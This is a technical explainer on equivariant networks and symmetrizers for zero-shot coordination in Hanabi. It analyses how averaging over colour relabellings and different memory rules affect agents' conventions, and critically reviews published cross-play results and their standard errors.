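This affects what the agent does. Suppose the network gives a hint a value of 5 and a play a value of 4 under one relabelling, and values of 1 and 4 under another. The hint averages 3 and the play averages 4, so the agent plays the card. If the agent had first chosen the highest-valued move under each relabelling, the choices would have split evenly between the hint and the play.

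If the outputs are probabilities, an agent can draw one relabelling at random at each step, run the network once and sample an action from the translated output, instead of averaging over every relabelling. Its chance of taking each action is then exactly the averaged probability. This does not work for values, because the agent has to average them before it can tell which is highest.

### One relabelling per step or per game

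Treutlein and colleagues also define a symmetrizer, which is the construction from the previous section. Theirs differs in games with several steps, because each agent draws one relabelling and keeps it for the whole game.

The two methods differ, for example, on a policy that always pulls lever A. EQC's formula turns it into an agent that picks a lever at random every round. Treutlein and colleagues' symmetrizer turns it into one that picks a lever at random in the first round and then keeps pulling it. Both agents are equivariant, but only the second lets a partner learn something by watching it.

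Written as policies, the two operations differ only in how they weight the relabellings. EQC's formula, applied to probabilities, weights them all equally:

$$S(\pi)(a \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \pi(g \cdot a \mid g \cdot \tau)$$

An agent that keeps one relabelling leaves evidence of its draw in its own past actions. Its symmetrized policy is

$$\Psi(\pi)(a \mid \tau) = \sum_{g \in G} w_g(\tau)\,\pi(g \cdot a \mid g \cdot \tau), \qquad w_g(\tau) \propto \prod_{k<t} \pi(g \cdot a_k \mid g \cdot \tau_k)$$

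where $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$, $\tau_k$ is its history up to that point, and the weights add up to 1. The weight $w_g$ is the probability that the agent drew this relabelling, given what it has done so far. If the agent has pulled B, and its policy would only ever pull A, it must have drawn the relabelling that exchanges them.

This can change the score. In a game that Treutlein and colleagues study, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. In each round they earn 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. If both players use the rule "pull A first; then pull A again if your partner pulled A, and otherwise toss a coin", they earn 2 in total.

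Now suppose each player draws one relabelling for the whole game. The first round earns 0 on average. If the players matched, both repeat their lever in the second round and earn 1; otherwise, both toss coins and earn 0 on average. The expected total is therefore 1/2, which Treutlein and colleagues show is the best possible other-play return in this game.

If each player instead averages over both relabellings at every step, the first round again earns 0. After a match, each player repeats its lever with probability 3/4, so the second round earns only 1/4. The player switches with probability 1/4 because the average includes the relabelled history in which it pulled B first. The rule never pulls B first, and after such a history it picks a lever at random. After a mismatch, each player moves to its partner's lever with probability 3/4, so they tend to swap levers and miss again, which earns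 −1/4. A match and a mismatch are equally likely, so the total is 0, the same as pulling levers at random.

The example shows a general difficulty for EQC. Some relabelled histories contain past actions that the agent would never have taken under those labels, so the network may not have seen such histories in training. It therefore also matters how an EQC agent carries information from one step to the next, which the formula does not specify.

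Drawing one relabelling per game has a different weakness. Treutlein and colleagues prove that if a learning algorithm has no built-in preference among labels, it does not change the algorithm's average cross-play score. Independent training runs already shuffle the labels. In the two-round game, half the runs would learn the rule with A and half would learn it with B. Two runs with the same rule earn 2, and two with different rules earn −1, so the average is 1/2 even without the draws.

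Averaging at every step lowers the cross-play score in the two-round game, but in Hanabi it raised or preserved the average score of every type of agent that Muglich and colleagues tried.

### Training with EQC, or adding it afterwards

The most direct way to use EQC is to put the symmetrizer around an untrained network and train the combination by self-play. The relabelling matrices stay fixed while the weights change. Muglich and colleagues call this sound but say it takes too much computation for large groups, since every training step has to process every relabelled copy. They propose two procedures that need less.

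One method, called G-OP, restricts other-play to the chosen group. For each example in a training batch, it draws a single relabelling from $G$ and updates the ordinary network on the relabelled example. The agent uses the full symmetrizer only when it plays. Training on $C_5$ exposes the network to the five relabellings that the symmetrizer will later use. If the network has learned to respond to them consistently, the symmetrizer's averaging changes its play very little.

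The other procedure symmetrizes an already trained agent, whatever the training method. It requires no further training, only access to the network and a list of relabellings. Muglich and colleagues call this a "coordination-improvement operator". They expect it to help because averaging combines how the agent would act under several labellings, and because the resulting agent treats all of them consistently.

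Neither reason guarantees a better agent, as the two-round game shows. Muglich and colleagues point out a related problem: if a network's answers under different relabellings are unrelated, their average over a large group is close to uniform, and the symmetrized agent plays almost at random. Suppose an agent has learned "blue means play your leftmost card" and ignores other colour hints. Under $C_5$, exactly one relabelling makes any given hint look blue, so only a fifth of the average supports playing the card, whichever colour the partner hinted. Averaging removes the agent's preference for blue, but it also removes most of the signal.

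A trained agent therefore benefits most from averaging if much of its strategy already works under every labelling. The averaging can then reinforce what the relabelled copies have in common and weaken the private conventions on which they differ. G-OP makes this overlap more likely by training for it.

### What the averaging costs

At each decision, EQC runs the network once for every relabelling: 5 times for $C_5$, 10 for $D_{10}$ and 120 for $S_5$. The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel, but it still has to compute every run and store the intermediate results. A sixth colour would increase the full group from 120 permutations to 720. Muglich and colleagues therefore treat the choice of group as a setting to tune, and they used only $C_5$ and $D_{10}$ in their experiments.

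Tied weights avoid the repeated runs but can still require large layers. In van der Pol and colleagues' networks, the layers between the input and output store one number for every relabelling in the group, so they also grow with the group. A designer could instead store one number per colour, as in the five-colour layer above, but would have to set this up by hand.

Tying weights may also make learning easier. In Pong, van der Pol and colleagues found that their network with tied weights learned faster than an ordinary one that processed both the screen and its mirror image, mapped the second output back and averaged the two. This averaging is essentially EQC's formula for a group of two. However, the result comes from one game with one player and a very small group.

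### Frames and canonical forms

It is possible to keep an ordinary network and still avoid most of the runs. Frame averaging, the method of *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021), averages over a small set of relabellings that depends on the input. This set is called a frame and written $\mathcal{F}(x)$. The averaged network is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}(x)|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{F}(x)} K_g\,\psi(L_g^{-1} x)$$

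The inverse is now on the input side, but over a whole group this gives the same average as EQC's formula. The frame need not be a group. It only has to move with the input: if $h$ relabels $x$, the new frame must consist of the relabellings $hg$ for each $g$ in the old one. Each term then becomes

$$K_{hg}\,\psi(L_{hg}^{-1}L_hx) = K_hK_g\,\psi(L_g^{-1}x)$$

which is the old term with $K_h$ in front, so the average is equivariant. The fixed selection of two rotations in the lever example failed because it did not move with the input.

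A frame with only one relabelling amounts to canonicalisation, which translates every input into a standard form before it reaches the network. In Hanabi, an agent could number the colours in the order in which they appear in its history. Suppose its partner's first hand, from left to right, is yellow, white, yellow, red, green. Yellow becomes colour 1, white 2, red 3 and green 4, which leaves blue as colour 5. If red and blue are swapped in the history, blue becomes colour 3 and the network receives the same input. When the network outputs "hint colour 3", the agent hints red in the original game and blue in the swapped one.

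This takes one run of the network and respects all 120 permutations. If two colours have not yet appeared, their order is arbitrary, but either order produces the same input, so one run is still enough if the agent averages the outputs for the two colours.

A designer can also train a small equivariant network to choose the standard form, for example by scoring each colour and sorting the colours by score. This is called learned canonicalisation. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that frames in general are best understood as ways of choosing canonical forms, and uses this view to design better frames for other kinds of data.

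Despite this saving, canonicalisation has a drawback for coordination. It does not pool the network's answers under different labellings, so it does not weaken a private convention and only changes what the convention refers to. For example, "blue means play" becomes "colour 5 means play". In Hanabi the two players see different hands, so they may number the colours differently, and a hint about the sender's colour 5 may be about colour 2 in the receiver's numbering. If they number the colours in the order in which the team started the stacks, they get the stack-order code from the previous section, which can still differ between training runs.

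The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) notes that averaging a network over the whole group gives the equivariant function closest to the original network, measured by squared difference. This averaging therefore changes a trained agent's outputs as little as the symmetry allows, although a small change in outputs can still cause a large change in score. Averaging over a small frame does not necessarily give the closest equivariant function.

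### Symmetry between players

Many networks for multi-agent learning have a different symmetry built in, between the players. Muglich and colleagues cite several designs that treat agents as anonymous. If two teammates swap places, such a network swaps their outputs, or leaves its estimate of how well the team will do unchanged. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the same thing separately for each teammate.

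Running the same network on every agent does not prevent arbitrary conventions about labels. For robots that swerve to avoid each other, this makes them interchangeable, but one training run can still settle on swerving left and another on swerving right. Preventing this requires equivariance under the exchange of left and right.

Two Hanabi players can each be equivariant under colour permutations and still follow different strategies, with one giving most of the hints and the other playing most of the cards. If separate training runs assign these roles to different seats, a team that combines players from different runs may have two players who wait for hints.

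The game symmetries of Treutlein and colleagues cover both cases, because they can also exchange players. If $g$ turns player 1 into player 2, equivariance requires

$$\pi^2(g \cdot a \mid g \cdot \tau) = \pi^1(a \mid \tau)$$

The two players then have to use the same strategy up to relabelling, and they can take different roles only when something in their histories distinguishes them. EQC does not impose this condition in Hanabi.

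## How is equivariance kept when the network has a memory?

The symmetrizer formula takes an agent's whole history as one input, but a Hanabi agent receives one observation at a time and must carry forward what it needs from earlier ones. A designer who runs several relabelled copies of the network must therefore decide what each copy carries forward.

### What an LSTM carries forward

*Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple task that requires memory. A car moves left or right along a line, with a green flag at one end and a red flag at the other. Reaching the green flag gives a reward of 1, and reaching the red flag gives a reward of −1. The car can tell which end is green only while it is at a blue flag in the middle. After it leaves the blue flag, it observes only its position, and the correct move from the same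 position is left in some episodes and right in others.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a symmetric task of this kind with a single agent has at least one optimal policy that is equivariant over whole histories, so requiring equivariance doesn't lower the best return the agent can achieve. They also state in their theorem that this policy can be deterministic. That is false when the symmetry forces a random choice between tied actions, but choosing randomly between them doesn't reduce a lone agent's expected return.

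The Hanabi agents of Muglich and colleagues have two layers of a standard memory component, the long short-term memory (LSTM). Each layer maintains two lists of 512 numbers. The cell state $c_t$ is its long-term store, and the hidden state $h_t$ is its current output, which it also receives back at the next step. The layer updates them as follows:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = q_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

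The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content that the layer computes from its current input and $h_{t-1}$. The layer also uses this information to compute three lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The list $f_t$ sets how much of the old store to keep, $i_t$ how much new content to add, and $q_t$ how much of the store to pass on. Training determines what each entry in the store represents; one might record that the partner hinted red two turns ago.

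$m_t$ stands for the hidden and cell states together, and $x_t$ for the input at step $t$ alone. The network updates its memory by $m_t = F(x_t, m_{t-1})$ and outputs $\psi(x_t, m_{t-1})$.

### Three rules in a two-step example

Suppose a player receives two hints in a row, each red or blue, and then either plays or discards a card. Each observation contains only the latest hint. The only relabelling other than the identity swaps the two colours.

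Let the memory start at 0 and become $m = 1$ after a red first hint or $m = -1$ after a blue one. Similarly, let $x$ be 1 if the second hint is red and −1 if it is blue. An ordinary network has learned to play the card with probability

$$p = 0.5 + 0.3\,mx + 0.1\,m$$

The product $mx$ is 1 if the hints match and −1 if they differ, so the middle term expresses the rule "play if the hints match". Equivariance permits this rule but forbids the last term, which makes the agent more likely to play after a red first hint.

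The agent now runs a second copy of the network on the swapped colours and averages the two copies' probabilities of playing. The play action doesn't refer to a colour, so the second copy's probability doesn't need to be translated back to the original colours. The average depends on what is stored in each copy's memory.

If each copy keeps its own memory, the swapped copy receives both hints with the colours swapped, so it uses $-m$ and $-x$. It plays with probability $0.5 + 0.3mx - 0.1m$, and the average over the copies is $0.5 + 0.3mx$.

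EQC instead averages the copies' memories after every step. After the first hint, the copies hold $m$ and $-m$, so both continue with a memory of 0 and play with probability 0.5.

A designer can also keep only the unrelabelled copy's memory and share it with the swapped copy, which then works with $m$ and $-x$ and plays with probability $0.5 - 0.3mx + 0.1m$. The average probability across the two copies is $0.5 + 0.1m$.

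| Probability of playing | Red, red | Red, blue | Blue, red | Blue, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary network** | 90% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| **Separate memories** | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| **Averaged memory** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Shared memory** | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

With separate memories, the policy loses the colour preference, which equivariance forbids, and keeps the useful rule, which equivariance permits. Averaging the memories also gives an equivariant policy, but one that ignores the hints. With one shared memory, the policy loses the useful rule and keeps the colour preference.

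### Separate memories

The result for separate memories holds in general. Let $m_{t,g}$ be the memory of the copy that uses relabelling $g$:

$$m_{t,g} = F(L_g x_t, m_{t-1,g})$$

If someone relabels the whole history by $\phi$, the copy for $g$ reads $L_gL_\phi x_t = L_{g\phi}x_t$ at every step, so it ends up with the memory that the copy for $g\phi$ has under the original history. The copies exchange places, and the symmetrizer's average relabels its output by $\phi$, as the proof in the previous section requires. The exchange is exact only if all copies start with the same memory.

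Nguyen and colleagues obtain much the same structure by tying weights inside the LSTM. Its state contains one block of numbers per relabelling, and relabelling the history permutes the blocks. The state starts at zero, which no permutation changes. When they started it from random values, which breaks the equivariance, the agents performed worse, though still better than the competing methods.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried an ordinary LSTM inside an otherwise equivariant network, on four simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to find out which of two similar objects it can move and remember the answer. These agents started well but ended with much lower success rates. The experiment shows that memory matters for learning, but it does not test coordination because each robot worked alone.

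Separate memories would add little overhead to EQC, which already runs the network once per relabelling. With two LSTM layers of 512 units, each copy would store 2,048 numbers between steps, or 20,480 for the ten copies under $D_{10}$. Separate memories do not remove the difficulty with unfamiliar relabelled histories seen in the two-round lever game. Muglich and colleagues compared only averaged and shared memories.

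### What averaging removes from the memory

EQC updates both the hidden and the cell state by

$$m_t = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} F(L_g x_t, m_{t-1})$$

Muglich and colleagues call this a "non-obvious design choice", because $F$ is nonlinear and an average of its outputs may not be a sensible memory. They chose it to adjust the agent's short-term and long-term memory symmetrically.

Now relabel each step differently, by $\phi_1$ at step 1, $\phi_2$ at step 2 and so on. The update at step $t$ becomes

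$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} F(L_gL_{\phi_t} x_t, m_{t-1}) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} F(L_{g\phi_t} x_t, m_{t-1}) = m_t$$

because $g\phi_t$ runs through the whole group as $g$ does. The starting memory is the same, so the memory after step 1 is the same, and by repetition so is every later one. Only the relabelling of the current input affects the output, which changes by $K_{\phi_t}$. If every step has the same relabelling, this is ordinary equivariance over histories.

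But the agent now has more symmetries than the game does. Swapping red and blue in only the first hint leaves its memory unchanged, so the memory cannot record whether the two hints gave the same colour. Harsanyi and Selten's looser notion of symmetry has a similar drawback.

An averaged memory can still hold information that doesn't involve colour, such as ranks, card positions and the number of turns since a hint. It can also hold relations between colours within one observation, because each copy relabels colours consistently across the whole observation. For example, it can record that the partner hinted the colour of the tallest stack. If that stack is still the tallest later, the agent can work out which colour was hinted.

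Little in EQC's training pushes its agents to store colours in this indirect way. Both of the training procedures that need less compute train an ordinary network with an ordinary memory, and the averaging begins only when the agent is deployed. The network then has to act on averaged memories that may never have occurred in training.

### Why a shared memory can break equivariance

With a shared memory, $m_t = F(x_t, m_{t-1})$, exactly as in the original network. Write $S(x_t, m)$ for the symmetrized output when every copy uses memory $m$. For any fixed $m$, the usual proof gives

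$$S(L_\phi x_t, m) = K_\phi\,S(x_t, m)$$

Relabeling the whole history, however, also changes the memory from $m$ to some $m'$. The agent then outputs $K_\phi S(x_t, m')$, while equivariance over histories requires $K_\phi S(x_t, m)$. The two agree at the first step, when the memory is in its starting state. Later they generally differ, so the agent can still use its memory to follow a convention such as "play if the earlier hint was red".

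The fixed memory also prevents the agent from immediately comparing a new colour with a remembered one. In the example, it plays with the same probability after "red, red" and "red, blue". The unrelabelled copy can still detect the match and, unlike an averaged memory, store it, so in a longer game the agent could act on it one step later.

### The paper's claim about memory

Muglich and colleagues state that the symmetrizer makes a network equivariant for any values of the hidden and cell states, and that their propositions hold however a designer treats these states. Their proof is for a network with a single input. If that input is the current observation and the memory is a fixed constant, the first proposition, that symmetrizing makes a network equivariant, is correct under all three rules.

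Muglich and colleagues' definition of an equivariant policy is more demanding, because it relabels every action and observation in the history. Under this definition, the reasoning above gives different answers for different memories. This is an argument from the definitions, not a finding they report.

The first proposition then holds for separate and averaged memories but fails for a shared one. The second proposition, that the symmetrizer can produce every equivariant network, holds only for separate memories. In the two-step example, "play if the hints match" is an equivariant rule, but an agent with an averaged or shared memory can't follow it.

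The 2022 version of the paper makes the same claim for another proposition, which says that if two policies differ only by a relabelling in the group, symmetrizing turns them into the same policy. Muglich and colleagues conclude that cross-play between such policies becomes self-play. A shared memory can prevent this. The colour-swapped copy of the example network prefers to play after a blue first hint, and symmetrizing with a shared memory leaves the two networks with opposite preferences.

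### What Hanabi's observations already store

Hanabi agents depend on their memory less than the two-hint player does. PettingZoo's *Hanabi*, a documentation page for a library of multi-agent environments, describes a standard two-player observation of 658 bits, of which 350 track what past hints have revealed about the ten cards in the players' hands. Each card has 25 bits for the colour and rank combinations that are still possible, five for a revealed colour and five for a revealed rank. The observation also contains the partner's hand, the stacks and the discards.

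If its partner pointed out a red card many turns ago, an agent can therefore still see this in its current observation, along with the height of the red stack. Every relabelled copy of the observation changes the colour of the card and the stack in the same way, so the agent can match the two even if its memory holds no colours.

The encoding describes only the latest action in full, so the agent has to remember the order of older ones. Some of that order can be stored without reference to colour. For example, an averaged memory can record that the partner hinted the second card before the fourth, and the current observation then supplies their colours. But if two stacks are equally tall and nothing else distinguishes their colours, the agent cannot tell which stack the team started first, so it cannot use the stack-order code. Losing this code may even help in cross-play.

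PettingZoo also offers a "minimal" observation that leaves out the accumulated hint information. With this observation, an agent would have to remember the colours of its own cards from past hints, and averaging would remove much more of the information it needs. Muglich and colleagues built their agents on a different code base, the Hanabi Learning Environment, so details of their encoding may differ.

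### Averaged and shared memories in Hanabi

Muglich and colleagues tested the two rules on four types of trained agent, using $D_{10}$ and 5,000 games for each pair. Besides SAD and other-play agents, they used independent Q-learners, which learn the values of actions separately, and agents trained by off-belief learning, a method designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. The table gives average cross-play scores with standard errors.

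| | No symmetrizer | Shared memory | Averaged memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 2.52 ± 0.34 | 3.41 ± 0.41 | 3.61 ± 0.39 |
| **Independent Q-learners** | 10.53 ± 0.78 | 13.32 ± 0.68 | 13.62 ± 0.65 |
| **Other-play** | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 16.35 ± 0.54 | 16.48 ± 0.53 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 23.77 ± 0.06 | 23.88 ± 0.04 | 23.89 ± 0.04 |

Averaging scores higher in all four rows, but by at most 0.30 points, and each difference is smaller than the standard errors beside it. Both rules use the same trained agents, so comparing the rules pair by pair might reveal a real difference that can't be seen from these errors. Muglich and colleagues write that averaging tends "to slightly outperform" the alternative, which is about the strongest claim the results support.

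Most of the improvement comes from symmetrizing the response to the current observation. For the independent Q-learners, this alone adds 2.79 points with a shared memory, and averaging the memory adds another 0.30. This would be expected if Hanabi's observations already hold most of the colour information an agent needs. But both rules may also lose something useful, which the comparison can't rule out because it has no agents with separate memories. The scores also don't measure how far the shared-memory agents depart from equivariance. A researcher could measure this by replaying recorded games to them with the colours permuted throughout and comparing the action values at each step.

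## What did the Hanabi experiments with equivariant networks find?

Muglich and colleagues published the main Hanabi results for equivariant networks in 2022. In the first of two experiments, they trained new agents with EQC and compared them with other-play agents. In the second, they added the symmetrizer to already trained agents of four types, without further training. Each type had a pool of 5 to 12 agents from separate training runs, and every agent played 5,000 games with each of the others in its pool.

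All the agents learn by R2D2, in which a network with a memory learns to predict the value of each move from a large store of recorded games. The networks that Muglich and colleagues themselves trained each have one ordinary layer and two LSTM layers, and received a million updates.

### Agents trained for equivariance

In the first experiment, Muglich and colleagues trained ten agents with the group $C_5$ and ten with $D_{10}$. They used G-OP, a form of other-play restricted to the chosen group, and symmetrized the agents after training. They compared these agents with twelve other-play agents that Hu and colleagues had trained on all 120 colour permutations. The bombout rate is the share of games in which the team loses all three fuse tokens and scores 0.

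| | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Bombout rate in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Other-play** | 23.93 ± 0.02 | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 30.8% |
| **$C_5$-equivariant** | 23.96 ± 0.03 | 15.45 ± 0.47 | 24.3% |
| **$D_{10}$-equivariant** | 23.95 ± 0.03 | 16.08 ± 0.42 | 19.7% |

Muglich and colleagues conclude that both equivariant pools outperform other-play, even though the other-play agents trained on far more permutations. The scores support this only weakly. The $D_{10}$ agents lead by 0.76 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.77, calculated from the printed standard errors and assuming the two pools are independent. Chance alone would often produce a gap this large. The $C_5$ agents lead by only 0.13 points. Muglich and colleagues describe a permutation test for the $D_{10}$ comparison but don't report its p-value.

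The bombout rates differ more clearly. The equivariant agents lost fewer games outright but scored about two points less in the games they finished. A lost game counts as 0, so dividing each average score by the share of games that weren't lost gives the average score in finished games, which is 22.1 for other-play, 20.4 for $C_5$ and 20.0 for $D_{10}$. The equivariant agents may play more cautiously, or badly matched pairs may now finish with a poor score instead of bombing out. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

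### Why the first comparison is uneven

The pools differ in network design as well as equivariance. Hu and colleagues deliberately used four designs, with three seeds each, while the equivariant agents all have the simplest of these designs. In the other-play pool, the three agents with that design cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Cross-play scores dropped as the networks became more complex and different strategies emerged. A fair baseline would use only other-play agents with the simplest design, and it might well score above 16.

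One bad agent also has a large effect on the other-play average. Hu and colleagues report that the average rises from 15.32 to 18.28 when they leave out the worst of the twelve agents. That agent plays in 22 of the 132 pairings (counting both seat orders), so the two averages imply that it scored only about 0.5 points with the other eleven. It lowered the pool's average by about three points, roughly four times the lead of the $D_{10}$ agents. If one of the ten $D_{10}$ agents had done equally badly, that pool would have averaged about 13.

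Some evidence suggests that mixing designs does no harm in itself. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents for Yokai, another cooperative game, using 22 variants of the same program that differed in details such as the type of memory, the number of layers and the learning-rate schedule. Among the 11 variants that did well enough in self-play, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from their own variant and 4.85 with partners from others. But these agents learned by independent PPO instead of R2D2. In Hanabi the design seemed to matter, although three agents per design is very few.

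Muglich and colleagues warn that average cross-play scores can vary greatly between groups of agents. In their experience, changing the batch size, the number of graphics processors used for simulation, the network design or the seeds can shift the average. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing their new agents with agents that another team trained two years earlier.

The equivariant agents beat the plain version of other-play but not a stronger one that Hu and colleagues had also trained. Agents in the stronger version also learned to predict whether each of their cards was playable or discardable, and they averaged 22.07 in cross-play, about six points more than the best equivariant pool. Muglich and colleagues give no scores for G-OP agents without the symmetrizer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the averaging.

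### Adding the symmetrizer to finished agents

The second experiment avoids most of these problems because it compares each pool with a symmetrized copy of itself. The SAD agents trained by ordinary self-play, which does not discourage arbitrary conventions. The independent Q-learners also trained by self-play, but each treated its partner as part of the environment and estimated only the value of its own moves. The other-play agents are the same twelve as before.

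*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method behind the fourth type. An off-belief agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy had chosen them, while assuming both players will play well from now on. If the fixed policy is random, a hint conveys only its literal content, because a random player would have been equally likely to give that hint regardless of what else the hand contained. This agent is called level 1. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 player, and so on. Muglich and colleagues used five agents of level 5.

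| | No symmetrizer | $C_5$ | $D_{10}$ | Bombout rate, before and after $D_{10}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD (12 agents)** | 2.52 ± 0.34 | 3.61 ± 0.38 | 3.61 ± 0.39 | 87.2%, 82.0% |
| **Independent Q-learners (10)** | 10.53 ± 0.78 | 13.57 ± 0.66 | 13.62 ± 0.65 | 39.4%, 33.3% |
| **Other-play (12)** | 15.32 ± 0.65 | 16.07 ± 0.59 | 16.48 ± 0.53 | 30.8%, 24.6% |
| **Off-belief learning (5)** | 23.77 ± 0.06 | 23.77 ± 0.05 | 23.89 ± 0.04 | 0.56%, 0.22% |

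Symmetrizing with $D_{10}$ raised the average cross-play score of every agent type, but it closed less than a third of the original gap between self-play and cross-play: 5% for SAD, 13% for other-play, 24% for the independent Q-learners and 28% for off-belief learning. Symmetrized SAD agents still bombed out in more than four games out of five.

The gains also had different sources. In games where they did not bomb out, the other-play agents scored about the same before and after (22.1 and 21.9), so their whole improvement came from bombing out less often. The independent Q-learners' score in games where they did not bomb out rose from 17.4 to 20.4, which accounts for most of their gain.

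The $C_5$ symmetrizer lowered the off-belief agents' bombout rate but left their average score at 23.77, although Muglich and colleagues write that either group improves the cross-play of all four types. These agents already treated the colours nearly alike, so there was little to correct. Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has only one possible result for a given starting policy. If the starting policy treats all colours alike, as a random one does, the result must too, since otherwise relabelling the colours would give a second result. Real training only approximates this, and the symmetrizer may be correcting the small remaining errors.

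Muglich and colleagues tested the $D_{10}$ gains with permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle the "before" and "after" labels at random and count how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. They report p-values of at most 0.00028 for SAD, the independent Q-learners and other-play. For off-belief learning, the p-value is between 0.08 and 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They still describe the improvement from symmetrizing as "highly statistically significant", and they present the off-belief result as an advance on the best method of the time. A gain of 0.12 points from five agents is too uncertain to support that claim, and Forkel and colleagues have since reached higher scores with other methods.

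Muglich and colleagues take the gain for other-play as a sign that the other-play agents hadn't learned the symmetry completely, since a fully equivariant network would stay unchanged. As the two-hint example showed, however, averaging memories can change even an equivariant agent if it remembers colours. Their explanation is plausible, since the scores went up, but the increase doesn't prove it.

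### What the action matrices show

To see what hints meant to an agent, Muglich and colleagues borrowed a chart from Hu and colleagues, the conditional action matrix. It records how often a player answers a given move with a given reply:

$$P(a_t^i \mid a_{t-1}^j)$$

Here $a_{t-1}^j$ is player $j$'s move and $a_t^i$ is player $i$'s reply on the next turn. The published charts have a row for each of the ten hints (five colours and five ranks) and a column for each of ten replies (playing or discarding one of five cards). For each chart, Muglich and colleagues picked an agent at random and recorded 1,000 games of self-play.

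The independent Q-learner had clear private conventions, such as discarding its first card in response to a hint of the fourth colour. Symmetrizing it with either group made its replies more consistent.

Equivariance guarantees that the five colour rows become identical over enough games, though the rank rows can still differ. $C_5$ contains a rotation that turns blue into red, and the rotated deck is as likely as the original. If both players are equivariant, every game in which one of them hints blue therefore has an equally likely rotated version in which that player hints red. The reply is the same in both, because rotating the colours doesn't change the action of playing or discarding the first card.

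Unequal colour rows are thus good evidence of a convention that depends on colour names, but equal rows don't rule out other conventions. For example, the other-play convention that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card" gives five identical rows. Two players who choose every move at random would have equal rows too. The chart also averages over all situations in a game, so it can miss a convention in which a hint's meaning depends on the stacks or the last card played.

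### Why averaging can lead to random play

The risk of near-random play arises when an agent's answers under different relabellings are unrelated. Muglich and colleagues model these answers as random probability distributions over $k$ moves, with no move favoured, so each move has an expected probability of $1/k$. By the law of large numbers, the average of many such distributions gives every move a probability close to $1/k$.

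With 20 moves, each move has an expected probability of 5%. In a single random distribution, that probability has a standard deviation of about 4.8 percentage points. Averaging 5 independent distributions reduces this to 2.1 points, averaging 10 reduces it to 1.5, and averaging 120 reduces it to 0.4. An agent that drew its moves from the average of 120 would play almost uniformly at random.

The Hanabi agents average each move's values across relabellings and pick the move with the highest average, so they would still choose one move. But if the values under different relabellings are unrelated, the averages will be close together, and small accidental differences will determine the choice.

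Muglich and colleagues offer this as the likely reason why symmetrized SAD agents bombed out in 82.0% of games with $D_{10}$ and 81.9% with $C_5$, though such a small difference hardly needs an explanation. It is more informative that SAD agents gained from averaging at all, since they are known for highly specialised play. Their responses under different colourings must have had something useful in common. Muglich and colleagues didn't test whether this common part would still outweigh the harm from averaging over all 120 permutations.

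### Why the standard errors are too small

Twelve agents give 132 pairings, counting both orders of seats, but they come from only twelve training runs. If one run produces an odd convention, all 22 pairings that involve its agent score worse. Forkel and colleagues point out that earlier papers on zero-shot coordination, including the EQC study, estimate their standard errors as if the pairings were independent. The average score is unbiased, but the usual formula makes it look more precise than it is.

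Forkel and colleagues propose using each training run in only one pair. For a two-player game with $m$ separate pairs, which take $2m$ training runs, the estimates are

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} XP(\pi_{1,j}, \pi_{2,j}), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $\pi_{1,j}$ and $\pi_{2,j}$ are the two joint policies in pair $j$, and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the $m$ pair scores.

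The twelve agents in the other-play pool make only six pairs with no agent in common. The pool's standard error of 0.65 over 132 pairings corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5 points between pairings, and six independent pairs with that spread would have a standard error of about 3. The true standard error of the average over all 132 pairings is below 3 because the average uses more of the data, but above 0.65 because the pairings share agents. The five off-belief agents make only two pairs with no agent in common.

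The correction needs many more training runs for the same number of pairs. Forkel and colleagues used the usual formula instead for their own main Hanabi results, partly because a single two-player run took more than 40 hours.

Cross-play scores also tend to form separate clusters, as Wolski and colleagues observed in Yokai. This makes sense if some pairs happen to share a convention and others don't. A small pool can therefore easily miss a cluster or overrepresent it. In one of their pools, three of the eight agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. If every agent played with every other, 18 of the 28 pairs would include at least one of those three.

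These problems affect the first EQC experiment most, because it compares separate pools and its differences are small. The second is more convincing because it uses the same agents before and after, and the $D_{10}$ average rose for all four types. Its exact p-values are less certain, since Muglich and colleagues don't say whether their permutation tests accounted for the shared agents.

### Conventions that the two groups leave open

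$C_5$ contains only 5 of Hanabi's 120 colour permutations and $D_{10}$ only 10, so they still allow conventions based on the order of the colours around a circle. With red fixed in place, the other four colours can be arranged in $4! = 24$ ways. Under $D_{10}$, a clockwise order and its reverse count as the same, which leaves 12.

The general rule gives the same numbers. Relabelling a policy by a member of its own symmetry group $G$ leaves it unchanged, so the 120 permutations produce only $120/|G|$ different versions of the policy. That is 24 versions if the symmetry group is $C_5$ and 12 if it is $D_{10}$.

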